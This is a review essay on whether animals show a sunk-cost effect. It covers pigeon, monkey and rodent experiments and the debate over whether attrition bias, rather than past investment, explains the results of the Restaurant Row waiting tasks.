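The first dispute about sunk costs in animals concerned how biologists reasoned. In 1972 Robert Trivers proposed that the parent that has invested less in its young is more tempted to desert them, because it has less to lose. Richard Dawkins and T. R. Carlisle replied in *Nature* in 1976 that this reasoning repeated the mistake of the governments that kept paying for Concorde. A parent should instead compare its current brood's prospects and remaining needs with what it could gain by breeding again. Selection might well have produced parents that act on this comparison, even if biologists described them as protecting an investment.

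### Past investment and future value in the field

Four years later Dawkins and Jane Brockmann described an animal that seemed to commit the fallacy. A female digger wasp stocks a burrow with paralyzed katydids as food for her larva. Sometimes two females stock the same burrow, and when they meet they fight over it. The winner gets the whole store, whoever caught it, so both should fight equally hard. But Dawkins and Brockmann found that how long a wasp was willing to fight depended on how many katydids she had brought herself. A wasp that had brought four of a burrow's five katydids would fight as if for four, and her rival as if for one.

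Dawkins and Brockmann suggested that a wasp may be unable to assess the total contents of the burrow. If so, the prey she brought herself would be her best evidence of its value, and fighting in proportion to that amount could be the best rule available to an animal with such limited senses.

In most field cases, past investment and future value rise together. A bird that has fed its chicks for two weeks rather than two days has older chicks, which are more likely to survive. That alone is a reason to defend them more fiercely. It also has less of the season left to raise a replacement brood. Researchers can remove some of the young, as R. J. Lavery did with cichlid fish in 1995, so that brood size no longer reflects past effort. But a parent that has worked harder may be in worse condition and have fewer future broods, which would again make the present one worth more.

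Hal Arkes and Peter Ayton reviewed the animal evidence in 1999 and found no unambiguous case of a sunk-cost error. They concluded that future costs and benefits could explain every reported example, according to Fujimaki and Sakagami (2016) in *Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes the Sunk Cost Fallacy*. They traced the human error to a rule against waste that adults apply too widely. Animals and young children are less likely to follow abstract rules. Pattison, Zentall and Watanabe (2012), in *Sunk Cost*, mention that the argument also includes stronger selection on animals' ability to choose optimally.

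On this reading, the animal evidence supports the claim that optimization removes sunk-cost behavior, and people are the exception because of their culture. But the lack of a clear case in animals was weak evidence, because field studies that could not separate past investment from future value could also have missed a real effect. A better test required an experimenter to control how much more time or effort the animal had to invest.

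### Pigeons that could start again

Anton Navarro and Edmund Fantino built such a test in 2005. Four pigeons could peck a food key or an escape key. The food key delivered grain after 10 pecks on half the trials, after 40 on a quarter, after 80 on an eighth and after 160 on the remaining eighth. A single peck on the escape key canceled the trial and started a new one. At the start of a trial, the average number of pecks needed is

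½ × 10 + ¼ × 40 + ⅛ × 80 + ⅛ × 160 = 45.

If 10 pecks bring no food, the trial must be one of the three longer kinds, and the average number still needed rises to

½ × 30 + ¼ × 70 + ¼ × 150 = 70.

The bird should therefore quit after the tenth peck. Pecks without food are evidence of a bad trial, whereas at the silent feeder described earlier, time without food was evidence that food was near. The bird's uncertainty about which kind of trial it is in therefore does not justify continuing.

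Comparing 70 pecks with 45 understates the advantage of quitting because, as Macaskill and Hackenberg (2012) point out in *The Sunk Cost Effect with Pigeons*, the bird can also quit the next trial if its first 10 pecks fail. A bird that always does so needs an average of two trials per food delivery, with 20 pecks on the food key and one on the escape key. It therefore averages 21 pecks per food delivery, while a bird that never quits averages 45.

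In one version the food key changed color after the 10th, 40th and 80th pecks, and in the other it stayed white. Navarro and Fantino (2007), in *The Role of Discriminative Stimuli in the Sunk Cost Effect*, reprint each bird's results. With the color changes, all four pigeons quit every long trial in all five sessions for which data survive. With the white key, one bird completed at most 4% of the long trials, while the other three completed 97% to 100%.

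The pigeons had experienced the color changes first, so the three that persisted already had plenty of practice at quitting. Switching also took little more than one peck, but they no longer had the signal that marked the tenth peck. Navarro and Fantino conclude that animals persist when they cannot tell that their prospects have become worse. The task also rewarded persistence, because every trial a bird completed ended in food, whereas a peck on the escape key never produced food directly.

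Fujimaki and Sakagami object to calling this a sunk-cost fallacy. The governments behind Concorde knew that it would lose money. Only the pigeons that saw the colors change had comparable information, and none of them persisted. By that standard, the experiment supports Arkes and Ayton's position.

The design also lacks the comparison the basic test requires, because no bird faces an average of 70 more pecks without having pecked at all. If such a bird would also keep pecking the food key, the three persistent pigeons' mistake had nothing to do with their first 10 pecks.

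Navarro and Fantino later gave the same task to students, who pressed computer keys for imaginary dollars after reading instructions that explained the escape key. In the second session, the 39 students without color signals completed 57% of the long trials on average, and the 29 with signals completed 35%. Most students either nearly always persisted or nearly always quit. With signals present, the pigeons did better than the students, as Arkes and Ayton would expect. But the pigeons had far more practice and were working for real food.

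### How the price of persistence and past experience matter

Macaskill and Hackenberg varied how many pecks persistence required of four pigeons, while keeping the smallest requirement at 10 pecks. In one condition, quitting at the right moment took 17 pecks per food delivery and persisting took 47. In another, quitting took 30 and persisting 45. All four birds persisted in at least one condition where quitting took fewer pecks, mostly where the two numbers were close. A second experiment changed the requirements but kept the ratio between these two numbers the same. Across both experiments, this ratio was the best predictor of persistence for two of the three birds tested, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.84. Nothing they measured predicted the third bird's behavior.

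The pigeons usually quit somewhat late, after between 10 and 20 pecks. A bird that has gone far enough past the best quitting point can do better by continuing. On the original schedule, a bird that has reached 30 pecks has an even chance of food within the next 10. If it goes on to 40 and restarts only if no food comes, it can expect to make 10 more pecks plus half of the 22 that a restart takes on average, or 21 in all. If it restarts immediately, it can expect to make 22. A forward-looking bird that has overshot should therefore sometimes continue for a while, but this can't explain why birds completed trials of 160 pecks.

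Adding signals, using a key light that flashed at different rates, reduced persistence in 10 of 13 comparisons. It eliminated the error in one bird but only reduced it in the other two. Signals also caused some pigeons to quit when they should have persisted, including under a schedule where persisting required 103 pecks per food delivery and quitting required 175. A bias toward protecting past investments would not produce that mistake. Macaskill and Hackenberg suggest that the birds may have been escaping a light they associated with hard work.

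In a final experiment, the best strategy for two pigeons was to peck past the first possible payoff and quit if the second didn't come. Food required 10 pecks on 10% of trials, 20 on 70%, and 200 or 300 on the rest. A bird that quit after 20 pecks needed an average of 24 pecks per food delivery, compared with 109 if it quit after 10 and 65 if it never quit. Both birds learned to quit soon after the twentieth peck, even without signals. Once their behavior had settled, one never completed a long trial, and the other completed 2% of them in a single condition. Pigeons can evidently keep rough track of their own pecks and use the count to decide when to quit.

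The same two researchers also tested whether experience could remove the error. In Macaskill and Hackenberg (2012), *Providing a reinforcement history that reduces the sunk cost effect*, five of six pigeons persisted when first exposed to Navarro and Fantino's schedule. One of the five began to quit when the researchers doubled all the requirements. The other four persisted even after a second doubling, when quitting at the right moment would have taken 81 pecks per food delivery and persisting took 180.

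Macaskill and Hackenberg then reduced the smallest requirement to 10 pecks and left the others at 160, 320 and 640. All four birds began to quit and completed at most 1% of the long trials. Afterward, the researchers went back through the earlier schedules, starting with the largest. The table shows the percentage of long trials that each bird completed before and after this training.

| Possible requirements (pecks) | Bird 250 | Bird 456 | Bird 457 | Bird 1770 |
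|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 40, 80, 160: before | 98 | 100 | 99 | 95 |
| 10, 40, 80, 160: after | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 20, 80, 160, 320: before | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20, 80, 160, 320: after | 98 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| 40, 160, 320, 640: before | 97 | 98 | 82 | 96 |
| 40, 160, 320, 640: after | 98 | 1 | 52 | 98 |

Persistence almost disappeared on the original schedule, even though the pecks already made and those still to come had not changed. The birds still completed at least 95% of the longer trials on another schedule where persisting was best, so they had not simply learned to give up. These results fit poorly with a fixed tendency to honor past effort. The birds seem to have persisted at first because they had not yet learned what quitting was worth, which a bird cannot learn if it never uses the escape key. Of the 39 students Navarro and Fantino tested without signals, 14 never pressed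 the escape key in either session.

Persistence kept these pigeons from learning about the alternative, which is a problem for one defense of sunk-cost bias. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, suggests that the bias may be useful to individuals because it encourages learning. Persistence might still teach an animal more about the task it has begun.

The results on the largest schedule are harder to interpret. Three of the four birds still persisted there after training, one of them about half the time. The birds had invested 40 pecks instead of 10 by the time they should have quit, so the larger sunk cost could explain their persistence. But 40 pecks are also harder to count than 10. Bird 456, the only one that quit consistently, did so at erratic moments, often before 20 pecks or at around 60. Macaskill and Hackenberg favor the counting explanation and mention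 unpublished data that agree with it. *A good time to leave?*, a study of waiting time, also supports it. Pigeons in that study kept responding through long intervals that ended without food, and whether they escaped depended on how well they could tell long intervals from short ones.

Animals can also carry a rule over from a situation where persistence is rewarded. In a 2006 experiment that Macaskill and Hackenberg describe, De la Piedad, Field and Rachlin gave pigeons two keys. Food became more likely the longer a bird stayed on the first key, but it arrived unpredictably on the second, where staying longer made no difference. The longer the pigeons had spent on the second key, the more likely they still were to stay, though this tendency weakened when persistence led to no food at all.

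### Choosing whether to finish or switch

A different design lets an animal choose between finishing a task it has begun and switching to one that takes less work. Shigeru Watanabe first tried this in 2009 with four pigeons. They had learned that one color required 30 pecks for food and another required 10. After some pecks at the 30-peck color, a bird could finish or switch. Three of the four preferred to finish even when switching would have taken fewer pecks. But switching also meant moving to another key, which may explain the preference.

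Pattison and colleagues removed that difference in an experiment with eight pigeons. They also raised the alternative's requirement from 10 pecks to 15. A bird first made 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 pecks on a center key showing the 30-peck color. The center key then went dark, and both side keys lit up. One showed the same color and required the rest of the 30 pecks. The other showed the alternative color and always required 15. The bird therefore had to move to a side key whether it persisted or switched.

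When finishing the original task and switching each took 15 pecks, the pigeons finished 70.6% of the time. When finishing took 20 pecks and switching took 15, they still finished 43.8% of the time. Pattison and colleagues estimated that unbiased birds with the same trouble telling the two amounts apart would have finished about 31% of the time. Five birds clearly showed a bias toward finishing, one mostly chose the same side regardless of color, and two behaved almost optimally.

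Before the main experiment, each bird learned to choose the 15-peck color over the 30-peck color at least 90% of the time. It then practiced finishing and switching equally often, and both earned food. No signal showed how many pecks remained, so the bird had to keep track of its own pecks.

An alternative explanation is that the pigeons preferred finishing because the number of pecks it took varied, from 5 to 25. Animals often prefer a variable requirement to a fixed one with the same average. In a second experiment, the pigeons chose between the two colors without any prior investment, and the variable option again took 5 to 25 pecks. They chose it only 26.2% of the time in the first session, which Pattison and colleagues take as evidence that the earlier bias depended on the investment. But the figure rose in every session and reached 61.9% by the seventh, so their argument depends heavily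 on the first few sessions.

A pigeon that had just pecked a red center key might also have chosen the red side key because the colors matched. In *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* (2023), Thomas Zentall, one of the three experimenters, writes that pigeons have a natural bias to match, perhaps because a bird that finds one good food item should look for others like it. In the same review, he treats the pigeon results as a sign that the human urge to continue failing projects may have a biological basis.

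In *Sunk cost and work ethic effects reflect suboptimal choice* (2013), Paula Magalhães and Geoffrey White came closer to isolating the effect of investment. Pigeons made some choices after 35 pecks on the center key and others after none. After the 35 pecks, they tended to stay with that key even when the alternative required less work. When the requirements were higher, they also preferred the key that required more work on trials without any investment, so a learned preference for options that require more work may account for part of the result.

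A year later, Fujimaki and Sakagami compared an investment of one peck with one of 35 and reported that the larger investment strengthened the bias. This is better evidence of sunk-cost sensitivity than a completed trial in Navarro and Fantino's task, because it shows the effect of changing the amount invested. A preference for the same color could also explain the result, but only if it grew with the number of pecks. It may have, since a bird sees the color for much longer while making 35 pecks than while making one.

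### Whether rewards for hard work produce the effect

Fujimaki and Sakagami designed their experiments to meet their three requirements for a true sunk-cost fallacy. The animal must continue because of its past investment rather than future prospects, continuing must leave it worse off, and a signal must show that continuing is the wrong choice.

In the last of three experiments, four pigeons chose between a yellow key that required 2 pecks and a red key that required 5 or 6. Both keys gave the same amount of food with the same probability. Some choices came with no earlier task, some followed 10 pecks on a red center key, and some followed a green light unrelated to either option. The earlier pecks didn't reduce the number required afterward. In the baseline condition, each bird chose red less than 10% of the time, which shows that it could tell which key required fewer pecks.

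Fujimaki and Sakagami then added 48 trials per session in which a bird pecked a red center key 15 or 16 times and always received 6 seconds of access to food, twice the usual amount. Three of the four birds began to choose red more often after the 10 red pecks, but not in the other two situations. The effect was weak, as none of the three chose red even half the time and one strongly favored the left key. Two earlier experiments, with four different pigeons in each, had used shorter food rewards and produced only one doubtful case.

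These birds could see which option required less work, and switching carried no penalty, but their training had rewarded persistence with the red key. A bird that had pecked red 10 times had learned, over dozens of trials a day, that more red pecks brought a large and certain reward. It may have expected the same from the red side key. That expectation was wrong, since red now led to the ordinary amount of food only half the time, but choosing by expected food is still forward-looking. The experiment shows how experience can create persistence, but not that the birds valued the 10 pecks they had already made.

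### Monkeys that tracked a moving target

Julia Watzek and Sarah Brosnan extended this work to primates in *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys show sunk cost effects in a psychomotor task*. A monkey used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving circle. The monkey received a food pellet after 1 second on half the trials, 5 seconds on a quarter and 7 seconds on the remaining quarter. If the cursor left the circle, the trial ended without food and the next one began at once.

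After 1 second without a pellet, the monkey should have quit, because it could expect to track for 5 more seconds, compared with 3.5 on a new trial. As with the pigeons, the best policy does better than that comparison suggests, because a monkey that always quits after 1 second needs an average of two trials, and so 2 seconds of tracking, for each pellet. Quitting also takes a little effort, because the monkey must catch the target again. That effort makes finishing slightly better for a monkey that has reached 5 seconds, since it has 2 seconds left, the same as the average for starting over.

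Capuchins and rhesus monkeys both completed nearly all the 1-second trials. For capuchins, the odds of completing a trial were about 11 times lower when it lasted 5 seconds and 19 times lower when it lasted 7. For rhesus monkeys, they were only 4 and 5.5 times lower, so the rhesus monkeys persisted more. In another condition, the background turned light gray after 1 second and dark gray after 5. These signals reduced the odds of completing a long trial by a factor of 2.4 to 2.9 in capuchins and 1.3 to 1.5 in rhesus monkeys, but both species still completed some long trials.

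Training had strongly favored persistence. To enter the test, a monkey had to earn the pellet on at least 80% of trials in two separate blocks at each of four stages, the last with durations of up to 8 seconds. Thirteen of 26 capuchins and 6 of 7 rhesus monkeys passed, so the test included only monkeys that were good at finishing trials. Durations in training were equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the maximum, so the expected time left fell as a trial went on, as at the silent feeder. A monkey that applied this lesson in the test would persist more the longer it had tracked. The monkeys did quit more long trials as testing went on, which suggests that they were learning the new odds, but the increase leveled off well before they stopped persisting.

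Watzek and Brosnan also compared trials with equal time remaining. For example, a monkey has 2 seconds left when it is 3 seconds into a 5-second trial or 5 seconds into a 7-second trial. When the time left was the same, the monkeys were more likely to finish the longer trial, in which they had already spent more time.

This looks like the basic test, but the monkeys had different information. At 3 seconds, a monkey can't tell whether 2 or 4 seconds remain, so it should expect 3 on average. At 5 seconds without a pellet, only 2 can remain. The gray backgrounds don't remove this difference, because light gray covers everything from 1 to 5 seconds in both kinds of trial. The monkeys that had continued longer therefore had evidence that their prospects were better. Attrition bias could also have contributed.

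### Conflicting results

Laboratory tests have produced conflicting results even within the same species. Magalhães, White and colleagues reported in 2012 that rats commit the sunk-cost error in a lever-pressing task. *Rats behave optimally in a sunk cost task* (Yáñez, Bouzas and Orduña, 2017) reported the opposite. The effect of signals also varies. Color changes eliminated persistence in Navarro and Fantino's pigeons, flashing lights only reduced it in two of Macaskill and Hackenberg's pigeons, and monkeys persisted despite a change of background. Because the species, signals and training all differed, these experiments can't show which difference matters.

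In a 2016 review, *The sunk cost effect across species*, Magalhães and White rejected Arkes and Ayton's view that the effect is exclusive to humans. They argued that larger investments increase persistence in both people and other animals, which calls for an explanation that doesn't depend on human culture. Laboratory work shows that animals without a rule against waste can persist even when quitting would save them effort. On Navarro and Fantino's schedule, a pigeon that never quits makes 1,800 pecks for 40 food deliveries, when 840 would be enough.

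By persisting, the animals lost mostly effort and time. In Macaskill and Hackenberg's experiments, a session normally continued until the pigeon had earned all 40 deliveries, and the pigeons received extra food afterward to keep their weight steady. The monkeys got their full daily diet however they performed. Persisting was dominated behavior if the animal would rather do less work for the same food, but these experiments provide little evidence about how many offspring a wild animal would lose by persisting.

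In most of these experiments, the animal must also use its own count or an imperfect signal to estimate how much work remains. An animal that persists may therefore be misjudging the remaining work rather than responding to its past investment. Separating these explanations requires a task that signals exactly how much work or waiting remains at every moment, as the tones do in the waiting tasks for rodents.

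## Waiting experiments with rodents and the dispute over attrition bias

The waiting tasks for rodents come from A. David Redish's laboratory at the University of Minnesota.

In an early version, Wikenheiser and Redish ran rats around a circular track with three evenly spaced feeders. Each feeder's delay stayed the same for a whole session, and the researchers used six different sets of delays. By their calculation, a rat trying to earn food as fast as possible would have waited only at the feeder with the shortest delay. The rats nearly always waited at the medium one too, and often at the longest.

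Wikenheiser and Redish attributed this to sunk costs, including the energy the rats had spent running to each feeder. But energy couldn't be the whole explanation, because the distance was the same in every session, yet the rats were more reluctant to skip a feeder when time was more valuable. The experiment also lacked the comparison that the basic test requires, and a plain reluctance to leave any feeder would have produced much the same behavior.

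### Restaurant Row

Brian Sweis, Redish and colleagues made that comparison in *Science* in 2018, using 32 mice and 10 rats. Their task, Restaurant Row, is a maze with four feeding sites, each offering a different flavor of food. The animal visits the sites in a fixed order and has a limited time to earn its food for the day. *Sticking with the wrong choice* (2018), a University of Minnesota press release, gives the limit as an hour.

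Each site has two zones. When the animal enters the offer zone, the pitch of a tone signals a delay, chosen at random from 1 to 30 seconds. The animal can skip the offer and go on to the next site, or accept it by stepping into the wait zone. The countdown starts only then, and the tone falls in pitch as the delay runs down. The animal can still quit at any time, but it then loses the offer and has to move on.

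In *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay*, 65 students did a version with videos. They had 30 minutes to collect four-second clips from four categories, and a download bar showed the delay for each clip. They too could skip an offer, or accept it and quit later.

Sweis and colleagues compared moments when the remaining delay was the same but the time already spent in the wait zone differed. In all three species, subjects that had waited longer were more likely to stay until the reward came. Time in the offer zone had no such effect, although it used up session time just as fast. Redish was cautious about the finding, telling Scientific American that it was "one data point."

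### How sorting can imitate a sunk-cost effect

The comparison matches the delays but not the animals' motivation. Suppose mice make 100 visits to a feeder. On 50 visits the mouse is very hungry and never quits. On the other 50 it is only mildly interested and has a one-half chance of quitting in each 10-second block. The table shows the average result.

| Time already waited | Visits still in progress | Visits that complete the next 10 seconds | Share |
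|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| 10 seconds | 75 | 62.5 | 83% |
| 20 seconds | 62.5 | 56.25 | 90% |

The share rises although no visit's chance of quitting depends on the time spent. Half of the mildly interested mice leave in each block, so the very hungry ones make up a growing part of those that remain. After n blocks, the share completing the next one is

(1 + ½ⁿ⁺¹) / (1 + ½ⁿ),

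which approaches 100% as n grows.

The same numbers can look like a positive result in the basic test. Suppose there are 100 such visits for each of three offers, with delays of 10, 20 and 30 seconds. When 10 seconds remain, the mice have waited 0, 10 and 20 seconds, and 75%, 83% and 90% of those still present go on to earn the pellet. An observer who knew only the delays would conclude that mice with identical prospects stayed more often because they had already waited longer.

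### Ott and colleagues' model

*Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents* (Ott, Masset and colleagues, 2022) argued that this kind of sorting could explain the 2018 result. It gives the example of an economist who sometimes joins a long line for her favorite coffee. On some days she wants it badly and stays, and on others her interest fades and she leaves. The days when she has already waited a long time are therefore mostly days when she wanted the coffee badly from the start.

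They turned this into a simulation of Restaurant Row. The simulated agent has a "willingness to wait", measured in seconds, and follows four steps:

1. When an offer arrives, its willingness takes a random value from a bell curve with an average of 18 seconds and a standard deviation of 5.
2. It accepts the offer if its willingness is greater than the delay.
3. In each second of waiting, its willingness changes by a random amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 3.
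4. It quits if its willingness falls below the delay that remains.

The agent's decision rule uses only its current willingness and the remaining delay. Yet over a million simulated offers, the agent was more likely to finish the longer it had already waited, even when the time remaining was the same.

Sorting happens twice in this model, first when the agent accepts an offer. With these settings, it accepts about 73% of 15-second offers but about 8% of 25-second offers. When it accepts, its willingness to wait averages about 20 seconds for the shorter offer and about 27 for the longer one. When 10 seconds remain of each, the agent on the longer offer has waited 10 seconds more, but it was also more willing to wait from the start.

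The second round of sorting happens during the wait, when agents whose willingness to wait drifts downward tend to quit. The agents still waiting are therefore mostly those whose willingness has drifted upward or stayed high. Ott and colleagues report that this sorting is enough to produce the sunk-cost pattern even if every visit starts with the same willingness.

They describe the simulation as a toy model and don't claim it reproduces everything the animals did. They argue that almost any fluctuation in motivation, whether from hunger, stress or lapses of attention, would produce a false sunk-cost effect in this kind of analysis. They make the same objection to the comparison of matched times in *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys show sunk cost effects in a psychomotor task*. The objection also applies to *Parametric shift from rational to irrational decisions in mice*, a lever-pressing study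 that related the share of trials completed to the number of presses already made and the number remaining.

### The reply from Redish and colleagues

After Ott and colleagues (2021) posted a first version of their paper, Redish, Sweis and colleagues (2021), in *Sunk cost sensitivity in mice, rats, and humans*, simulated the model under other versions of the task and rejected it as incompatible with the data. In their published reply a year later, Redish and colleagues found the model a useful description of how animals change their minds, but denied that attrition was the reason it worked.

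To test this, they changed the model so that the agent accepted every offer. That weakened the sorting at acceptance, but the apparent sunk-cost effect was at least as large as before. They also ran the model with 36 combinations of settings, varying how much willingness differed between visits and how much it drifted during a wait. For each combination, they measured attrition by how steeply the average initial willingness of the remaining agents rose with the time waited. This measure had almost no linear relationship with the size of the sunk-cost effect across the combinations.

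These simulations show that sorting by initial willingness is not the main source of the effect in the model. They don't rule out attrition, because the measure counts only initial willingness and misses sorting by drift. Ott and colleagues had already named drift as a second source of attrition. For example, two agents may both start with a willingness of 20 seconds, but then one drifts down and quits while the other drifts up and stays.

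Redish and colleagues argue instead that the sunk-cost effect is built into the model, because its stay-or-quit decision depends directly on time spent. In the model, the willingness an agent needs to stay falls by one second for every second it waits. The effect shrank when they held the required willingness fixed at the original delay, and disappeared when they also prevented willingness from rising during a wait.

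The falling requirement, however, is the remaining delay. If one agent is 5 seconds into a 15-second wait and another is 15 seconds into a 25-second wait, both need a willingness of 10 seconds to stay, even though the second has waited longer. In the altered model, the first would need 15 seconds of willingness and the second 25, so the agent that had waited longer would need more. An agent whose willingness can only fall also becomes less inclined to stay as time passes. Both changes therefore work against persistence, and they could hide the effect of attrition without showing that attrition was absent.

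The disagreement is partly about how to define sensitivity to sunk costs. Redish and colleagues define it as commitment that grows with time spent, and the simulated agents do show that pattern as a group. But if it means that time already spent causes an agent to choose differently, a group can show the pattern without any agent having the bias.

### Patterns in the animals' choices

The reply also contains new analyses of real choices. Each animal had a threshold for each flavor, the delay at which it accepted about half of the offers. If a mouse with an 18-second threshold accepts a 25-second offer, it has made a bad deal by its usual standard, and the remaining delay stays above the threshold for the first 7 seconds of the wait. Redish and colleagues found that time already spent increased persistence mainly while the remaining delay was above the threshold. The difference was clear in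 five of six datasets from mice, rats and people, though not in the original 65 students.

They conclude that the animal is reconsidering a mistake and finds it harder to correct once it has wasted more time. This could plausibly explain a real sunk-cost effect, but sorting can produce the same pattern. When little of the delay remains, nearly every animal stays, so those that have waited a long time can't differ much from those that haven't. Redish and colleagues list the stronger effect after bad deals among the observations that simple drift models can't explain, but their own simulation of Ott's model also concentrated the effect where the remaining delay was above the threshold.

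Their comparison with individual animals is more damaging to the model. An animal with steady preferences accepts nearly all delays below its threshold and skips nearly all those above it, but this cutoff is less sharp if the animal's willingness to wait varies. The researchers used the sharpness of the cutoff to estimate how much each mouse's or rat's willingness varied between visits. They then checked whether the model could match both the size of the animal's sunk-cost effect and its baseline, which is how its chance of finishing depended on the delay when it had just begun to wait. In every data set, the model got at least one of the two wrong. For the mice, it could match the sunk-cost effect only with the wrong baseline.

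This is good evidence against Ott's particular equations. It is weaker evidence against attrition, because the 100 visits in the example above show the same false effect without a bell curve or any drift. In a better model of attrition, willingness might change in sudden jumps or differ more between hungry and well-fed animals. To reject attrition in general, Redish and colleagues would have to show that no realistic pattern of motivation fits the data.

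Some mice, rats and people show a strong sunk-cost effect and others show none, which the reply again treats as a difficulty for simple models. But Ott's model produces larger or smaller effects depending on how much willingness varies, so individual differences alone can't settle the dispute. The failed matches for individual animals are stronger evidence.

### Conditions that strengthen or weaken the effect

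Duin, Aman and colleagues (2021), in *Certainty and Uncertainty of the Future Changes Planning and Sunk Costs*, trained eight rats on two square mazes with four feeders each. On one maze, the delays were random, from 1 to 30 seconds. On the other, each feeder kept the same delay for the session, for example 4, 12, 18 and 26 seconds, so a rat could learn all four in one lap. On both mazes, a falling tone signaled the remaining delay. The rats showed a sunk-cost effect on both, but it was smaller on the maze where they could know the delays in advance.

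Redish and colleagues also report that the rats made more consistent choices when they knew the delays. The sunk-cost effect began as soon as these rats started to wait, but with random delays it began only after about 5 seconds. These mazes had no separate offer zone, and the researchers suggest that the rats used the first few seconds to decide whether to accept, and began to count the time as an investment only after that.

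Attrition could account for both details. More consistent choices suggest that motivation fluctuated less, which would leave less variation for attrition to sort. Sorting also can't start until some animals leave. With random delays, the rats slowed down at every feeder and left only after considering for a few seconds. When they knew the delays, they often ran straight past the feeders they didn't want, so the less willing rats dropped out at once.

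The reply examined whether the first few seconds count toward the sunk cost once an animal has decided to stay. Results from rats without an offer zone suggested that they don't, while those from mice that ignored their offer zone suggested that they do. The evidence is thin because it depends on whether a slightly curved line fits better than a straight one, and among the rats the curve fitted better only after the researchers left out one extreme case. They say the difference between the rats and the mice could come from the species, the task or both.

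Results from people are also difficult to interpret. In an online version of the video task described in *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay*, some participants also had to watch for a subtle color change in a button. The sunk-cost effect disappeared in this group. Redish and his co-workers take this as a sign that sunk costs affect people only when they attend to the countdown. Ott and colleagues reply that the distracted participants may have had a different goal, and point out that these participants quit fewer than 4% of the low-value offers they had accepted. With so little quitting, neither attrition nor a real sensitivity to sunk costs could produce much of an effect.

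People rarely quit in related tasks either. In *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation*, Huynh, Alstatt and colleagues (2021) had participants walk through a virtual maze to earn videos or, in another version, snacks. After the first version of the task, participants quit only 0.7% of the waits they had stepped up to, and 62 of 296 people ever quit. The claim that people and rodents share the bias therefore depends on a small number of human decisions to quit.

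### Why the effect's absence from the offer zone matters

A second in the offer zone uses up as much of the animal's session as a second in the wait zone. If all time already spent made animals more likely to keep waiting, long deliberation before accepting an offer should also make them less likely to quit. It doesn't, so a general sensitivity to time spent can't explain the results.

The difference between zones also counts against an explanation based on hunger. If passing time makes food more valuable by making the animal hungrier, it should do so in both zones. Redish and colleagues make this point against models in which the animal's need grows with time, adding that such models don't explain why people behave similarly when waiting for videos. Hunger could still differ between visits and contribute to attrition bias, but a few extra seconds of hunger can't explain why the animal stays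 in the wait zone.

A real sunk-cost effect could fit the difference between the two zones if the effect depends on commitment. An animal that leaves after accepting an offer gives up a choice it has made, whereas one that leaves earlier is still choosing. Redish and colleagues suggest that separate decision processes may operate in each zone. They also propose that the countdown may increase motivation, because the animal has learned to associate it with food.

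Ott and colleagues agree that the two decisions probably involve different processes, but do not consider this evidence for sunk costs. Time in the wait zone sorts animals by willingness to wait because the unwilling ones leave. Time in the offer zone may not sort them this way, since an animal may linger there because the choice is hard or because it isn't paying attention. As long as deliberation time is unrelated on average to the chance of finishing, attrition would also produce an effect only in the wait zone.

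An efficient animal would never deliberate in the offer zone, because it could step into the wait zone and think while the delay counted down. Yet mice and rats spend more time in the offer zone as they gain experience. Redish and colleagues suggest that quitting may become difficult once the wait has begun, so the animals learn to decide beforehand. If so, the animals are adapting to a real difficulty in quitting, which attrition alone doesn't explain. But Ott and colleagues note that nobody knows what determines how long the animals deliberate, or why they do it when it doesn't improve their decisions.

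Duin and colleagues also found that rats on both of their mazes gave less weight to travel time and to time spent lingering after a meal than to time spent waiting for food. A rat maximizing its food intake would weigh all this time equally, so the rats depart from the economic standard even where attrition isn't in question.

### What each account implies about forward-looking choice

If waiting itself makes an animal more likely to stay, its behavior in Restaurant Row comes close to directly violating forward-looking choice, since a few more seconds should hardly change its energy reserves. The mistake can also reduce how much food a mouse gets, because staying for a bad offer leaves less time to collect food elsewhere. The pigeons and monkeys mostly didn't lose food this way. A defender of coherence could still explain the behavior as a preference for finishing, if other tasks showed one.

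If attrition explains the result, each animal may be comparing only its current motivation with the remaining delay, and the data aren't evidence against forward-looking choice. But the animals still wouldn't be fully coherent. Ott and colleagues themselves observe that a perfect decision maker wouldn't accept a guaranteed reward and then abandon it without new information or a change in the terms. A mouse that accepts a 20-second offer and leaves after 8 seconds earns nothing, and would have saved those 8 seconds by skipping the offer.

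Whether leaving was a mistake depends on why the mouse's willingness changed. If its need for food fell during those 8 seconds, leaving may have been the right response. If random brain activity altered its valuation, the mouse lost time for no gain. Ott and colleagues call their agent rational because it takes the best action according to its valuation at each moment. That standard is weaker than maximizing one stable utility function, and an agent can meet it and still waste time by changing its mind.

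The zone difference narrows the possibilities to two accounts, and the matched comparisons in Restaurant Row can't distinguish between them. Redish and colleagues have good evidence that one simple attrition model is wrong in detail, but they haven't shown that the time spent causes the animals to stay.

### Assigning past waiting at random

Ott and colleagues propose separating motivation from time spent by changing the offer at a random moment during the wait. For example, a tone could signal a new delay unrelated to the first, and researchers would compare animals that had waited different lengths of time before the change. In their simulation, this removed the false effect from the ordinary agent. The test also detected a real bias in another agent, whose willingness to wait they had set to rise by one second for every second it waited.

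The proposal assumes that the animal values the new offer from scratch. The simulated agents draw a new willingness to wait when the offer changes, but a real mouse that was very hungry before the change will still be very hungry after it. Mice that have waited 20 seconds for the change are the ones that didn't leave earlier, so random timing might not remove the attrition bias.

Preventing the animals from leaving would solve that problem. Suppose every mouse accepts the same 30-second offer and a gate then closes behind it. After a randomly chosen 5 or 15 seconds, the tone switches to signal 10 seconds left and the gate opens. Because no mouse could quit during the hold, the two groups should be equally motivated on average. With the mixture of mice in the earlier example, 75% of each group would stay for the last 10 seconds if time spent had no effect. A higher share among those held for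 15 seconds would point to a real effect of waiting. However, the switch shortens the wait by 15 seconds for one group and 5 for the other, and a forced wait may not feel like an investment. Holding other mice for the same times away from the feeder would help separate the effect of waiting for the pellet from the effect of time in general.

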